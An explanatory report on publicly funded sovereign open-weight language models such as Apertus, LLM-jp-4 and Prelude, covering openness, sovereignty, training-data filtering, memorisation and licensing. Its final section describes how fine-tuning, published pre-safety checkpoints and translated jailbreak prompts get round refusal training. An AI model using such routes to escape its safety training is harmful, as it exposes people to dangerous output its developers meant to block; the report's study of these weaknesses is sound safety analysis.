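# Safety and governance choices in publicly funded sovereign open-weight language models

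## What is a publicly funded sovereign open-weight model?

A publicly funded sovereign open-weight model is a large language model that public institutions pay for, that a country or region can run and develop on its own terms, and whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and change it. Switzerland, Japan, Spain, Portugal, Singapore and the European Union have backed such models, and South Korea supports companies that build them.

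Most people know language models as a service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, and users send their questions there. These companies can monitor for misuse, change the model quickly or cut off a customer. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this with copies that others download and run themselves. It therefore makes most of its safety decisions before release, when it chooses what data to train on, what to teach the model to refuse, which licence to attach and what to test.

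### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text, such as short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks and single digits. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights. Prelude 9B, which the European consortium OpenEuroLLM published in 2026, has about 9.09 billion weights, and the files that contain them total 18.2 gigabytes and fit on a USB stick.

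The weights start as random numbers, so the model's first predictions are useless. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, adjusts the weights to make the predictions useful. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and records the probability p the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then computes the loss, which is the average of −log p. The loss is zero for perfect prediction and grows as the model gives the right token less probability. For every weight, the program calculates which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. For Prelude, each such step covers 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens. The run takes about 1.19 million steps on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), for a total of 10 trillion tokens.

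Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions like it. OpenEuroLLM announced its base model, *Prelude 9B*, with a warning that it has "no refusal behaviour or conversational ability" and needs further training before use as a chatbot.

That further training is short compared with pretraining. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the newest models from the Japanese consortium LLM-jp. Pretraining used 10.5 trillion tokens in two phases, with a higher share of mathematics and code in the second. A "mid-training" stage of 1.2 trillion tokens improved question answering and increased the length of text the models can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Post-training then had two steps. Supervised fine-tuning made two passes through about 5.4 billion tokens of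 example questions with written-out reasoning and answers. Direct preference optimisation used pairs of answers to the same question and raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model trained on 154,561 such pairs.

The example answers make up less than a thousandth of all the training text, but training on them turns a base model into an assistant. This stage includes safety post-training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Anyone who has the weights can then train the model further on a small dataset of their own. This is called fine-tuning, and it can add a skill, a language or a style, or remove the refusals.

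### What a developer can publish, and the levels of openness

Each of these stages produces something a developer can publish or keep private. Before pretraining, the developer has the text and the code that collected and cleaned it. Pretraining adds the settings, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. Prelude's training program saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, so a researcher can study, for example, how the model learned Finnish over the course of the run. After pretraining, the developer also has the base model's weights, the example answers and preference pairs, the finished assistant's weights, and the test scores.

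*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open weights, open data and an open pipeline. A model has open weights if the developer publishes them. It has open data if the developer publishes all or a large part of the training data from every stage, including any text that another model generated. Lists of web addresses also count if they identify the sources and the mixture precisely enough for others to rebuild most of the collection, but the paper treats them as the weaker form because pages disappear and licences change. An open pipeline includes, at a minimum, the code for processing data, training, post-training and evaluation, with documentation. Developers differ on what else to include, and there is no consensus on logs or checkpoints.

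The three headings combine into these levels:

| What the developer publishes | Example |
|---|---|
| None of the three; users reach the model over the company's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 family |
| Data or pipeline, but no weights | None of note |
| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4 |
| Weights and data | SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights, data and pipeline | Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

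"Open-weight" covers the last four rows. A model in the last row is fully open, which Zingg and colleagues call "fully transparent". They draw up the scale to dispute the claim that full openness makes a model more secure.

A project's level of openness can change from one version to the next. AI Singapore published the data for the first SEA-LION. It built version 3 by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, and Zingg and colleagues classify that version as weights-only. A model built on another developer's model also has the same gaps in its documentation.

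The boundaries are also less clear than they look in a table. OpenEuroLLM announced Prelude as "fully open, end to end" while it was still preparing the data from the last phase of training for release. The University of Edinburgh, a partner in the separate EuroLLM project, also calls EuroLLM-22B fully open. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* entry records that the technical report describes the pretraining data and lists dataset versions. Whether that counts as open data depends on whether an outsider could rebuild the collection from the description.

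### Two sides of sovereignty

Governments usually fund these models because they worry about depending on a handful of foreign companies. Liu and colleagues give this reason for LLM-jp-4, arguing that reliance on outside developers may limit a country's ability to build and run AI that fits its own language and social needs.

Zingg and colleagues call a nation digitally sovereign if it has power over the digital systems it relies on and can decide for itself how to regulate them. In the case of language models, they divide sovereignty into control over existing systems and capacity. Control is the power to decide who can access, run, inspect and regulate a model. Capacity is the ability to develop the critical components, such as chips, data centres, training data and the models themselves, or to buy them without falling into a one-sided dependency.

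A fully open model supplies much of the control but far less of the capacity. Any government can run Apertus on its own machines, examine it and adapt it, and nobody can switch that copy off. Being cut off is a real danger, and Zingg and colleagues point to the export controls that the US government temporarily placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Models still age quickly, however, and a country that cannot train a successor has to wait for someone else's. Published data and code make it cheaper to start, but the country would still need chips, electricity and experienced engineers.

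A model can therefore be open without being sovereign, or the reverse. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and Apple's OpenELM are fully open, but neither is a national model. HyperCLOVA X THINK, from the South Korean internet company Naver, is completely closed. It may still serve South Korean sovereignty well, since the company, the servers and the regulator are all in the country, but a Korean university cannot download it.

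Even the public projects have only part of the capacity. LLM-jp needed 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips for a day and a half just to grade English web pages by educational value. It used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from Alibaba, to produce the sample grades, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write out reasoning and to judge answers during post-training. The dependence on chips is more serious than the dependence on models, because a foreign government can stop the next shipment. Alibaba and OpenAI cannot take back their models, since both have open weights and LLM-jp admits only models under open-source licences compatible with its own release plans.

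A rather different idea of sovereignty appears in Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. Finding no accepted definition in the academic literature, they went through policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government initiatives to see how people use the term. Their working definition has three parts:

1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in close alignment with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
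2. The training data is local, or the developer has selected it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. Someone presents the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones.

The definition is based on origin, content and presentation, with no requirement for openness and hardly any for capacity. Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model both qualify, although both began as Meta's Llama 3, which a country with no capacity of its own could also have downloaded. Mistral's and Alibaba's models qualify too. For the newer public models, the definition is somewhat too narrow. English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of Prelude's data, which is hard to describe as local, yet few projects have a better claim to be "sovereign" in Zingg and colleagues' sense.

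The choice of definition affects how the evidence should be interpreted. Chae and colleagues count models from six developers as sovereign. Five of these developers are companies (Mistral, Alibaba, Naver, LG and Thailand's SCBX), and the sixth, AI Sweden, is a national research centre. The study's safety tests therefore mostly cover commercial products with a national label, and provide little evidence about what a university does with public money.

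### Who builds the models and who pays

In this report, a public developer is a university, public institute, nonprofit or consortium that builds a model mainly with public money or public computing. The clearest examples are academic consortia, which receive much of their public support as computing time.

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which trained it on its Alps machine in Lugano. The project's funder is the Swiss Confederation, according to *Apertus* (2025) by USI, a university in Lugano. The developers' conference paper, *Apertus* (2026), describes a first release in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens from about 1,800 languages. The current version, 1.5, dates from 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). It continues the training of the first release and adds images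 and sound. Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, lists 4 trillion tokens of extra training for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one.

LLM-jp is a similar project, centred on Japan's National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute. The European Union has two such projects. EuroLLM brings together universities in Edinburgh, Paris and Amsterdam and the companies Unbabel and Naver Labs. It trained its 22-billion-weight model on MareNostrum 5, the public supercomputer in Barcelona, with money from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. OpenEuroLLM is larger. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) lists 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it.

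Publicly funded projects face limits on computing that commercial labs do not face in the same form. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced more than 10 million GPU hours on four European supercomputers, but three months later Hajič still said the main difficulty was a shortage of computing power for the final models. In Switzerland, Apertus uses a significant share of the available public machine time, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to the journalist Ibrahim (2026) that people argue about the allocation.

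State-backed companies form another group. In South Korea, the science ministry runs a competition for a national model and supplies hardware to the firms building the entries. By August 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports support of about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of the year and about 1,000 in the second. This support is substantial, given that the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on SK Telecom's entry, assumes 512 such chips for roughly 70 days of pretraining. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, relies more heavily on public funding. The European Commission funded its TildeOpen model through a competition for AI developers, and the model was trained on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland.

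The table lists the latest releases from the consortia and the state-backed companies. Several are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The size of this active part is in brackets, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Latest version | Developer | Public funder | Weights | Training tokens | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | Swiss Confederation | 8 and 70 billion | 19 and 17 trillion | July 2026 |
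| LLM-jp-4 | LLM-jp | Japanese state, via the National Institute of Informatics | 8.6 billion; 32.1 billion (3.8 active) | about 12 trillion | 2026 |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | EU, Digital Europe Programme | 9 billion | about 10 trillion | 2026 |
| EuroLLM-22B | EuroLLM consortium | EU, Horizon Europe | 22 billion | – | December 2025 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | South Korea (chips) | – | – | 2026 |
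| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | South Korea (chips) | 688 billion (33 active) | – | August 2026 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | South Korea (chips) | 250 billion (15 active) | 10 trillion | July 2026 |
| TildeOpen 1.1 | Tilde | European Commission | 30 billion | 2 trillion | first release 2025 |

The largest fully public model here, the largest Apertus, has about a tenth as many weights as SK Telecom's model. Except for TildeOpen, the models differ much less in the number of tokens they were trained on.

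State institutes work closer to government. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads Spain's ALIA, whose main model has 40 billion weights. Portugal launched Amália in July 2026, and *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026) describes it as the country's first model of its kind. The groups also build on one another's models. AI Singapore based one version of SEA-LION on Apertus, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that they did so because they knew exactly what data had gone into Apertus.

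The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle fits this category least well. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up as a nonprofit, and its OLMo models are among the best-known fully open ones. Private money has funded most of its work, but in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation pledged $75 million to its open models and Nvidia pledged another $77 million. OLMo is a useful comparison for the public projects because it is just as open but has relied much less on any national programme.

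### How far behind the strongest commercial models

The gap is large, though it varies by project and task. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus in its products, told Ibrahim that the first version was around two years behind the best American models at its launch in September 2025. That is one practitioner's estimate, but the Apertus team's own benchmarks also show the 70-billion-weight model trailing open-weight models of similar size, let alone the commercial leaders, in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5 narrowed the gap. Artificialy still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at agentic work, where a model carries out a multi-step task by itself, but often prefers it for translation between Switzerland's national languages.

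The developers' choice of comparison models also suggests what they are aiming for. Liu and colleagues compare LLM-jp-4 with two small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and find it competitive with them on benchmarks. OpenEuroLLM compares Prelude's English results with those of other fully open models of similar scale. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announcement, Imanol Schlag, a project leader, says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and offers it as a base for others to build on.

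South Korea does want to compete with the leading models. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the project aims for at least 95 percent of their performance. In the August evaluation, all four entries scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks. The best entry scored 47, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, and came from Motif Technologies, the team that the ministry eliminated. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) ranks Upstage's model first on average across a set of Korean tests, ahead of closed labs' "fast-tier" services, which are their quicker and cheaper models rather than their best.

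South Korean officials do not seem to regard this as enough. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government plans a separate programme for frontier models from March 2027, with a budget of 4.7 trillion won, and has not yet decided how to divide the work between the two efforts.

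## What do public developers disclose about their training data, and what do they filter out?

The main public consortia disclose far more about their training data than most commercial labs, and some exclude text that a commercial lab could use. Most of their filters protect the people who wrote the text or appear in it. The filters do much less to limit how someone could later use the model.

### How Apertus selects its text

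The Apertus developers have published each step of their data selection. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first version combines existing collections from other groups. The English pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the other languages mainly from FineWeb-2, a collection in 1,811 languages. Code, mathematics, Wikipedia and European Parliament proceedings are among the smaller sources. For version 1.5, EPFL's technical report links to a list of every training dataset with its version and licence, and anyone can download all the datasets.

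The Apertus team removed pages whose owners object to AI training. A site owner can state in a file called robots.txt which automated programs may collect the site's pages. Dataset builders who respect these files usually check them only at the time of collection. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2013 to 2023 would stay in most datasets, but Apertus leaves them out. The team downloaded the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English websites that contribute the most text and the top million in other languages. Where a file blocked a known AI crawler, the team deleted the blocked pages from all the web data from 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones.

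The rule has gaps. The team treated a site's text as usable if the site had gone offline or had no file, so an owner who closed a site years ago can't object this way. The check also works by web address, so it misses copies of an article on other sites.

For version 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, gives April 2026 as the cutoff for the pretraining data. But the institute reused its opt-out list from January 2025. The list doesn't include sites that began blocking AI crawlers after that date, so their opt-outs were honored only if whoever collected their pages respected the block at the time. Swiss AI promises in the model card to respect opt-outs "where possible".

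The team used pattern matching to replace email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and IBAN bank account numbers with markers. This step leaves in other personal data, such as names, home addresses and medical details, because it has no fixed format to match. The team also didn't apply the filter to code and mathematics, where harmless strings often look like personal data.

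People whose details remain can ask the developers to delete them. In the first use policy, quoted by a user on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the institute promised to regularly publish a file of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text that lets a program recognise the text without storing it. Anyone running the model could have used the file to block the details of people who had requested deletion.

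Version 1.5 has no such filter. Swiss AI says it will try to handle deletion requests by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it urges users to download them. Both methods depend on users to act. The new one also has a further weakness. Version 1.5 continues the training of version 1, and if a later version also continues from an earlier one, it will start from weights already trained on the deleted text.

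Another filter targets abusive language. The team trained a small classifier for each of nine languages on texts labeled for violence and for bias over race, gender, religion or ability. They then scored the web pages and removed the highest-scoring 5 percent in each language, regardless of whether most of that language's pages were harmless.

The filter also doesn't cover all the training data. The other 1,800 or so languages have no classifier. The team exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational English pages, reasoning that their makers had already selected them carefully. One of the two collections, FineWeb-Edu, was the largest source in the first stage of training. The labels don't include dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, which would need a separate filter.

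The rules on licences are strictest for post-training data. According to the Apertus conference paper, the team accepted a dataset only if its licence allowed redistribution and commercial use, and checked the licences of the smaller datasets inside larger mixtures. It rejected "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to publish the result on the same terms, so it excluded data from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

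The Swiss National AI Institute says it bans share-alike material from all its data for version 1.5. Yet its list includes People's Speech, a speech collection licensed "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY" (SA stands for share-alike), with no note of which part the team used. This may be harmless, but outsiders can ask about it only because the institute published the list.

### Goldfish loss

Filters can't catch every protected or private text, so the Apertus team also changed the training objective to stop the model from learning long passages word for word. Ordinary pretraining averages −log p over every token. Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves some tokens out of the average:

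L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, Gₜ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. If every Gₜ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary loss.

For example, if each word is one token, the method might leave out "island" in the sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at seven". The probabilities below are invented.

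| Token | Probability p | −log p | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 |
| ferry | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 |
| to | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| island | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| leaves | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| seven | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 |

The ordinary loss is the average of all eight values, or 1.96. The Goldfish loss leaves out the value for "island" and averages the other seven, which gives 1.92. Training with the Goldfish loss therefore adjusts the weights to make those seven words more probable, but not "island". The model still receives "island" as context when it predicts "leaves". If someone later prompts it with "The ferry to the", it can use only general patterns about ferries and may continue with "mainland".

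The gap has to fall on the same word every time the sentence appears in training. If it moved, the model would learn "island" on the next pass. The program therefore decides whether each token counts by hashing the 50 tokens before it, so identical passages get identical gaps.

Apertus leaves out about one in 50 tokens, which came to roughly 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion in the first version. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten gaps. If the model filled each gap correctly half of the time, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Shorter texts get less protection, and a phone number fits easily between two gaps. The model can also still learn a text's facts and style.

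### Does the model still memorise?

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues added passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, to the training data as a stand-in for copyrighted books. Some passages appeared once, others up to 128 times, and a control group was left out. After training, the team gave the base models the opening of each passage, between 50 and 5,000 tokens long, and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original text.

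The main measure was Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the original. Even unrelated English texts score above zero because common words line up by chance. In one set of runs with the 70-billion-parameter model, passages it had not been trained on scored 0.178 on average, and passages it had been trained on 128 times scored 0.188. The longest unbroken match grew only from 1.0 to 1.3 percent of the passage.

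In these runs, the model always chose the most probable next token and tended to fall into repetitive loops, which score low whether or not the model has memorised anything. The team therefore repeated the test with random sampling, which produced text almost as varied as the originals. The scores were 0.175 for unseen passages and 0.180 for those repeated 128 times. Repeating passages made almost no difference with either method.

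The model still reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages with a score of 0.7 or higher. All 22 came from canonical works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. These texts also appear many times elsewhere on the web, with different line breaks or spacing. A difference of one token changes the hash, so the gaps fall on different words. The model learns from one copy the words that another leaves out, until it has learned the entire passage.

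A failure rate of 0.2 percent is low, but it probably understates the risk for popular copyrighted texts. The planted passages were exact copies, which Goldfish loss handles best. Hit song lyrics, and agency reports that dozens of newspapers reprint with small edits, circulate in many versions, as the Bible does. Publishers are also likely to care most about these texts.

### LLM-jp-4 and the terms of other models

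LLM-jp is concerned less with what site owners want and more with what licences allow. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a system that assigns every dataset to one of five release levels:

| Level | Train internal test models | Train public models | Show extracts in a search tool | Republish the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| L2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
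| L3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| LX | yes | no | no | no |
| LZ | no | no | no | no |

The published models use only data from L1 to L3. Nearly all the pretraining data is L1, including patents, parliamentary minutes and web pages. The exceptions are a Japanese web collection of 25.7 billion tokens at L2 and a news collection of 12.5 billion tokens at L3. With these levels, the project can train on text it can't republish and still disclose which text that is. The rules also lead to different choices from the Swiss team's. LLM-jp-4's pretraining data includes 82 billion tokens from Reddit, while Apertus excludes Reddit data from post-training because of the data's share-alike licence.

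LLM-jp's rule of using only models under open-source licences protects its freedom to publish. Developers often use an existing model to grade, rewrite or generate training text, and some companies' terms limit what others may do with the output. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their services to build competing models. Meta's Llama licences impose naming rules on models that others train with Llama's output, and require a separate licence above a certain number of users. LLM-jp also applies its rule to other people's datasets, rejecting even permissively licensed ones if it finds that a restricted model was used to make them.

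This rule excluded FineWeb-Edu, one of the most widely used collections of English web text. Its makers had used Llama 3 to grade 450,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on the grades to select pages from the whole web collection. LLM-jp repeated the procedure with the same pages and instructions, but used Qwen3-32B for the grading, and ran the resulting classifier over all 24.5 billion documents. LLM-jp discarded the lowest-scoring 8.9 trillion tokens, kept the middle 6.3 trillion, and sampled the highest-scoring 2 trillion four times as heavily.

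LLM-jp also rebuilt a mathematics collection, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 3.1. The new version has 67.4 billion tokens, compared with 79.4 billion in the original. LLM-jp tested five possible changes to its training data in trial runs, and only adding this collection clearly improved results on either of two benchmark suites. The team could therefore follow its rule and still get useful data, although it had to repeat the computation.

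Apertus is less strict on this point. Its first version used FineWeb-Edu unchanged, along with EuroBlocks, a set of synthetic instructions from the EuroLLM project. According to *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025), either Llama 3 or an earlier EuroLLM model wrote these instructions. Both projects describe their data as legally compliant, but a dataset that passes one project's checks can fail the other's.

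LLM-jp's rule doesn't make every source of its training data open, either. Besides the mathematics collection, gpt-oss-120b rewrote much of the question-and-answer text for the middle stage of training. OpenAI released that model's weights under an open licence, which settles how LLM-jp may use the output, but didn't publish its training data. The model may have been trained on text that LLM-jp would have refused, and some of that could carry over into its output. Zingg and colleagues call such models opaque components and accept that even a fully open model may depend on them.

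### How other developers compare

OpenEuroLLM discloses almost as much as the Swiss and Japanese projects. For Prelude 9B, it documents the sources, the mixture and the number of tokens per language, and publishes the logs and checkpoints during training. Outsiders can look up how much Maltese text the model has been trained on and follow the loss curve.

EuroLLM has become more open over time. Martins and colleagues name their sources for the 9-billion-weight model, including a set of books, but don't list the pretraining collection among the material they released. With *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the consortium releases EuroWeb, its multilingual pretraining data, along with the code for pretraining and evaluation, so outsiders mostly no longer have to rebuild the collection from a description.

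Public money doesn't guarantee open data, however. ALIA's data is closed, and the developers of SEA-LION v3 can't know everything that was used to train the Llama and Gemma models it builds on. The developers of Bulgaria's BgGPT, which builds on Gemma 2, have the same problem. Commercial developers usually keep their data private, even when they publish weights. NVIDIA is the main exception. Zingg and colleagues count its Nemotron 3 models as fully transparent, although the company holds back some data it has no right to redistribute.

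| Model | Developer | What outsiders can learn about the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | public | Full list; all datasets open to download |
| LLM-jp-4 | public | Full list with sizes; nearly all the data open to republication |
| Prelude 9B | public | Sources, mixture and amounts per language |
| EuroLLM-22B | public | Multilingual data published as EuroWeb |
| ALIA | public | Data closed, code open |
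| SEA-LION v3 | public | Data closed, built on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | Most of the data published |
| Llama 4, Qwen 3, Mistral Large 3 | Meta, Alibaba, Mistral | Data closed |

NVIDIA also supplies data to the public projects. Apertus 1.5 trains on NVIDIA's collections of web pages and code, which come under the company's own licence. LLM-jp-4 uses about 490 billion tokens of NVIDIA's synthetic programming text in the middle stage of training. LLM-jp requires data licences for this stage to meet the Open Source AI Definition, a standard from the Open Source Initiative, but NVIDIA provides the text under its own "Data Access Agreement for Model Training". A university consortium may not have the computing power to generate that much text itself. If NVIDIA stopped publishing new collections, the public projects could keep the old ones but would need another source for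 the next model.

### The legal cost of openness

Publishing training data increases a developer's legal risk because people can check whether their work is in it. A novelist can search an open dataset for her book's title, whereas with a secret dataset she has to extract passages from the model or persuade a court to order disclosure. Zingg and colleagues point out that people can search for their personal data in the same way, and that current court cases suggest the openness of data could affect how judges treat its disclosure. The legal position is still unclear.

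The legal risk could also reach users, who might lose access to a model or become liable themselves. A government that relies on an open-data model may make lawsuits more likely by drawing attention to it. The more public developers disclose about their data, the easier they are to sue. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. Secrecy doesn't fully protect developers, though, because researchers have extracted training text from closed models by querying them.

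The Apertus team tries to limit the grounds for a lawsuit through opt-outs, licence checks and Goldfish loss. Two lawyers from the Swiss firm Vischer advised the project and wrote a separate assessment under Swiss law. Zingg and colleagues doubt that such methods resolve the legal question, because they are imperfect and no one knows whether a court will consider them sufficient. The approach may also lower the model's quality, since high-quality proprietary text improves a model and its owners are unlikely to let anyone publish it.

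Developers can instead ask data owners for permission. In the Netherlands, the GPT-NL project licenses data from publishers. The Swiss National AI Institute has no commercial licences with rightsholders and obtained no private datasets for Apertus 1.5. LLM-jp has at least one agreement, covering ichikara-instruction, a set of human-written Japanese questions and answers. The agreement lets LLM-jp release models trained on the set, including for commercial use. LLM-jp publishes only the parts of its post-training data whose licences allow redistribution.

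Unlike a robots.txt file, licensing gives writers and publishers a say and possibly payment. But it usually makes the data less open. A newspaper that sells access to its archive has little reason to let the buyer post the archive online, so developers who properly license news may disclose less of their training data than those who train on unblocked web pages. The open web is also much cheaper for a public developer with a small budget.

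Permission to use training data can also end. Zingg and colleagues note that some of the training datasets for Poro 34B, a Finnish model, are not public or no longer have their original licence. Nobody can now assemble the model's full training data from public sources, although copies of its weights remain in use.

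## Why train a model to refuse if anyone can undo the training?

Safety training determines how a model behaves for everyone who uses it as published, but it can't keep dangerous knowledge from someone willing to fine-tune the model. Removing dangerous text before pretraining is harder to undo with fine-tuning. The Apertus team makes much the same argument, but it built its data filters for other purposes.

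### The Apertus argument

In their report on the first version, Hernández-Cano and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has the weights can reverse safety training with further training. Refusals alone therefore can't contain dangerous information that the model picked up in pretraining.
2. Protection has to start with the pretraining data. The team points to its opt-outs, its personal-data filter and its toxicity filter.
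3. A model that refuses too much is less useful, and some harmful behaviour is impossible to suppress without ruining the model for certain jobs.
4. The team therefore doesn't pursue resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. It leaves this to guardrails, the filters and monitors that a host puts around a running model.

Fine-tuning does reverse safety training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier methods for making models resist tampering and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps or fewer. Safety training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves the knowledge from pretraining in the weights, so a little further training is enough to bring it out again. With Apertus 1.5, anyone can skip that training by downloading a version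 from before the safety training, because EPFL publishes the base models and the weights from each later stage.

But the team's filters don't target dangerous knowledge. If a scientific publisher blocks AI crawlers, some articles on dangerous viruses may disappear with the rest of the site, but the same facts are likely to remain elsewhere. In a laboratory protocol, the personal-data filter would at most mask an email address, and the toxicity filter would usually flag nothing. The educational pages that the team exempted from the toxicity filter are also a likely place for a model to learn hazardous science.

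Too much refusal makes a model less useful. A pharmacist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a dose, and a model that refuses the poisoner will also refuse the pharmacist. But developers can choose how cautious to make a model. In the Apertus team's own tests, several other fully open models, including EuroLLM-9B and two OLMo 2 models, gave harmful answers less often than Apertus. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless questions those models refuse.

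Leaving jailbreaks to the host is harder to defend. A visitor to a hosted chatbot can write prompts but can't fine-tune the model, so training that makes jailbreaks harder would work on this visitor no matter what other people do with their own copies. Guardrails can do the same job, but only if the host has them. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* introduces the organisation as the official international deployer of Apertus, meaning that it runs a service using the model, and offers a chat with the smaller model without a login. Swiss AI provides no output filter with version 1.5, so each deployer has to find or build a guardrail.

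Supporting many languages makes both approaches harder. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most safety work covers only English, and that translating a harmful request can be an effective jailbreak. Their post-training data covers 149 languages, and refusals would have to work in all of them. So would a host's guardrail, because one that works only in English can't block a harmful request in Romansh.

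### The case for safety training

Many deployers probably never change the model. According to EPFL, the canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus, and the Basel news site Bajour uses it to prepare local political news. A translation office or a newsroom has little reason to retrain a model and may not employ anyone who could, so its staff get whatever behaviour the developers trained into it.

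Safety training also makes casual misuse harder. Someone who types a harmful request into a chat window on impulse gets a refusal, and may well stop there. Removing the refusals through fine-tuning takes some skill, a dataset and suitable chips. But one skilled person can do this and post the altered copy, and then everyone else only has to download it. Refusals therefore help most in ready-made services, where the host chooses which copy to run.

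Deployers can also lose the protection by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models with one of the strongest safeguards developers can add after pretraining and trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The safeguard quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a public model on its own customer letters could weaken the refusals in the same way, so it should test the model again afterwards.

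### How public developers train for safety

To make the first Apertus, the team trained the base model on example answers and then on preferences between answers. For controversial topics, the team used the Swiss AI Charter, the project's published statement of values.

Version 1.5 has more training stages. In its technical report, EPFL lists supervised fine-tuning, a second round of it on long documents, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and direct preference optimisation. Only the smaller model then gets a final stage based on the charter. A deployer who switches to the larger model for its abilities therefore gets one that has had one fewer alignment stage.

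The team's approach to data has changed less, but Swiss AI's list of benchmarks for the new version includes WMDP, a set of questions that measures hazardous knowledge, and MultiJail, which tests jailbreaks in several languages. These test for the two problems that the team's filters and training don't solve.

Liu and colleagues trained LLM-jp-4 on a dedicated set of safety examples from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset of questions that call for a cautious answer. It has 1,462 questions for training and 336 for testing. They kept the dataset's original answers and added only the reasoning, whereas for most of their other datasets they had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write both the reasoning and new answers. They repeated the set 16 times in the training mixture. Even with this repetition, it makes up only about 10.5 million of the 5.4 billion tokens in each pass, or 0.2 percent.

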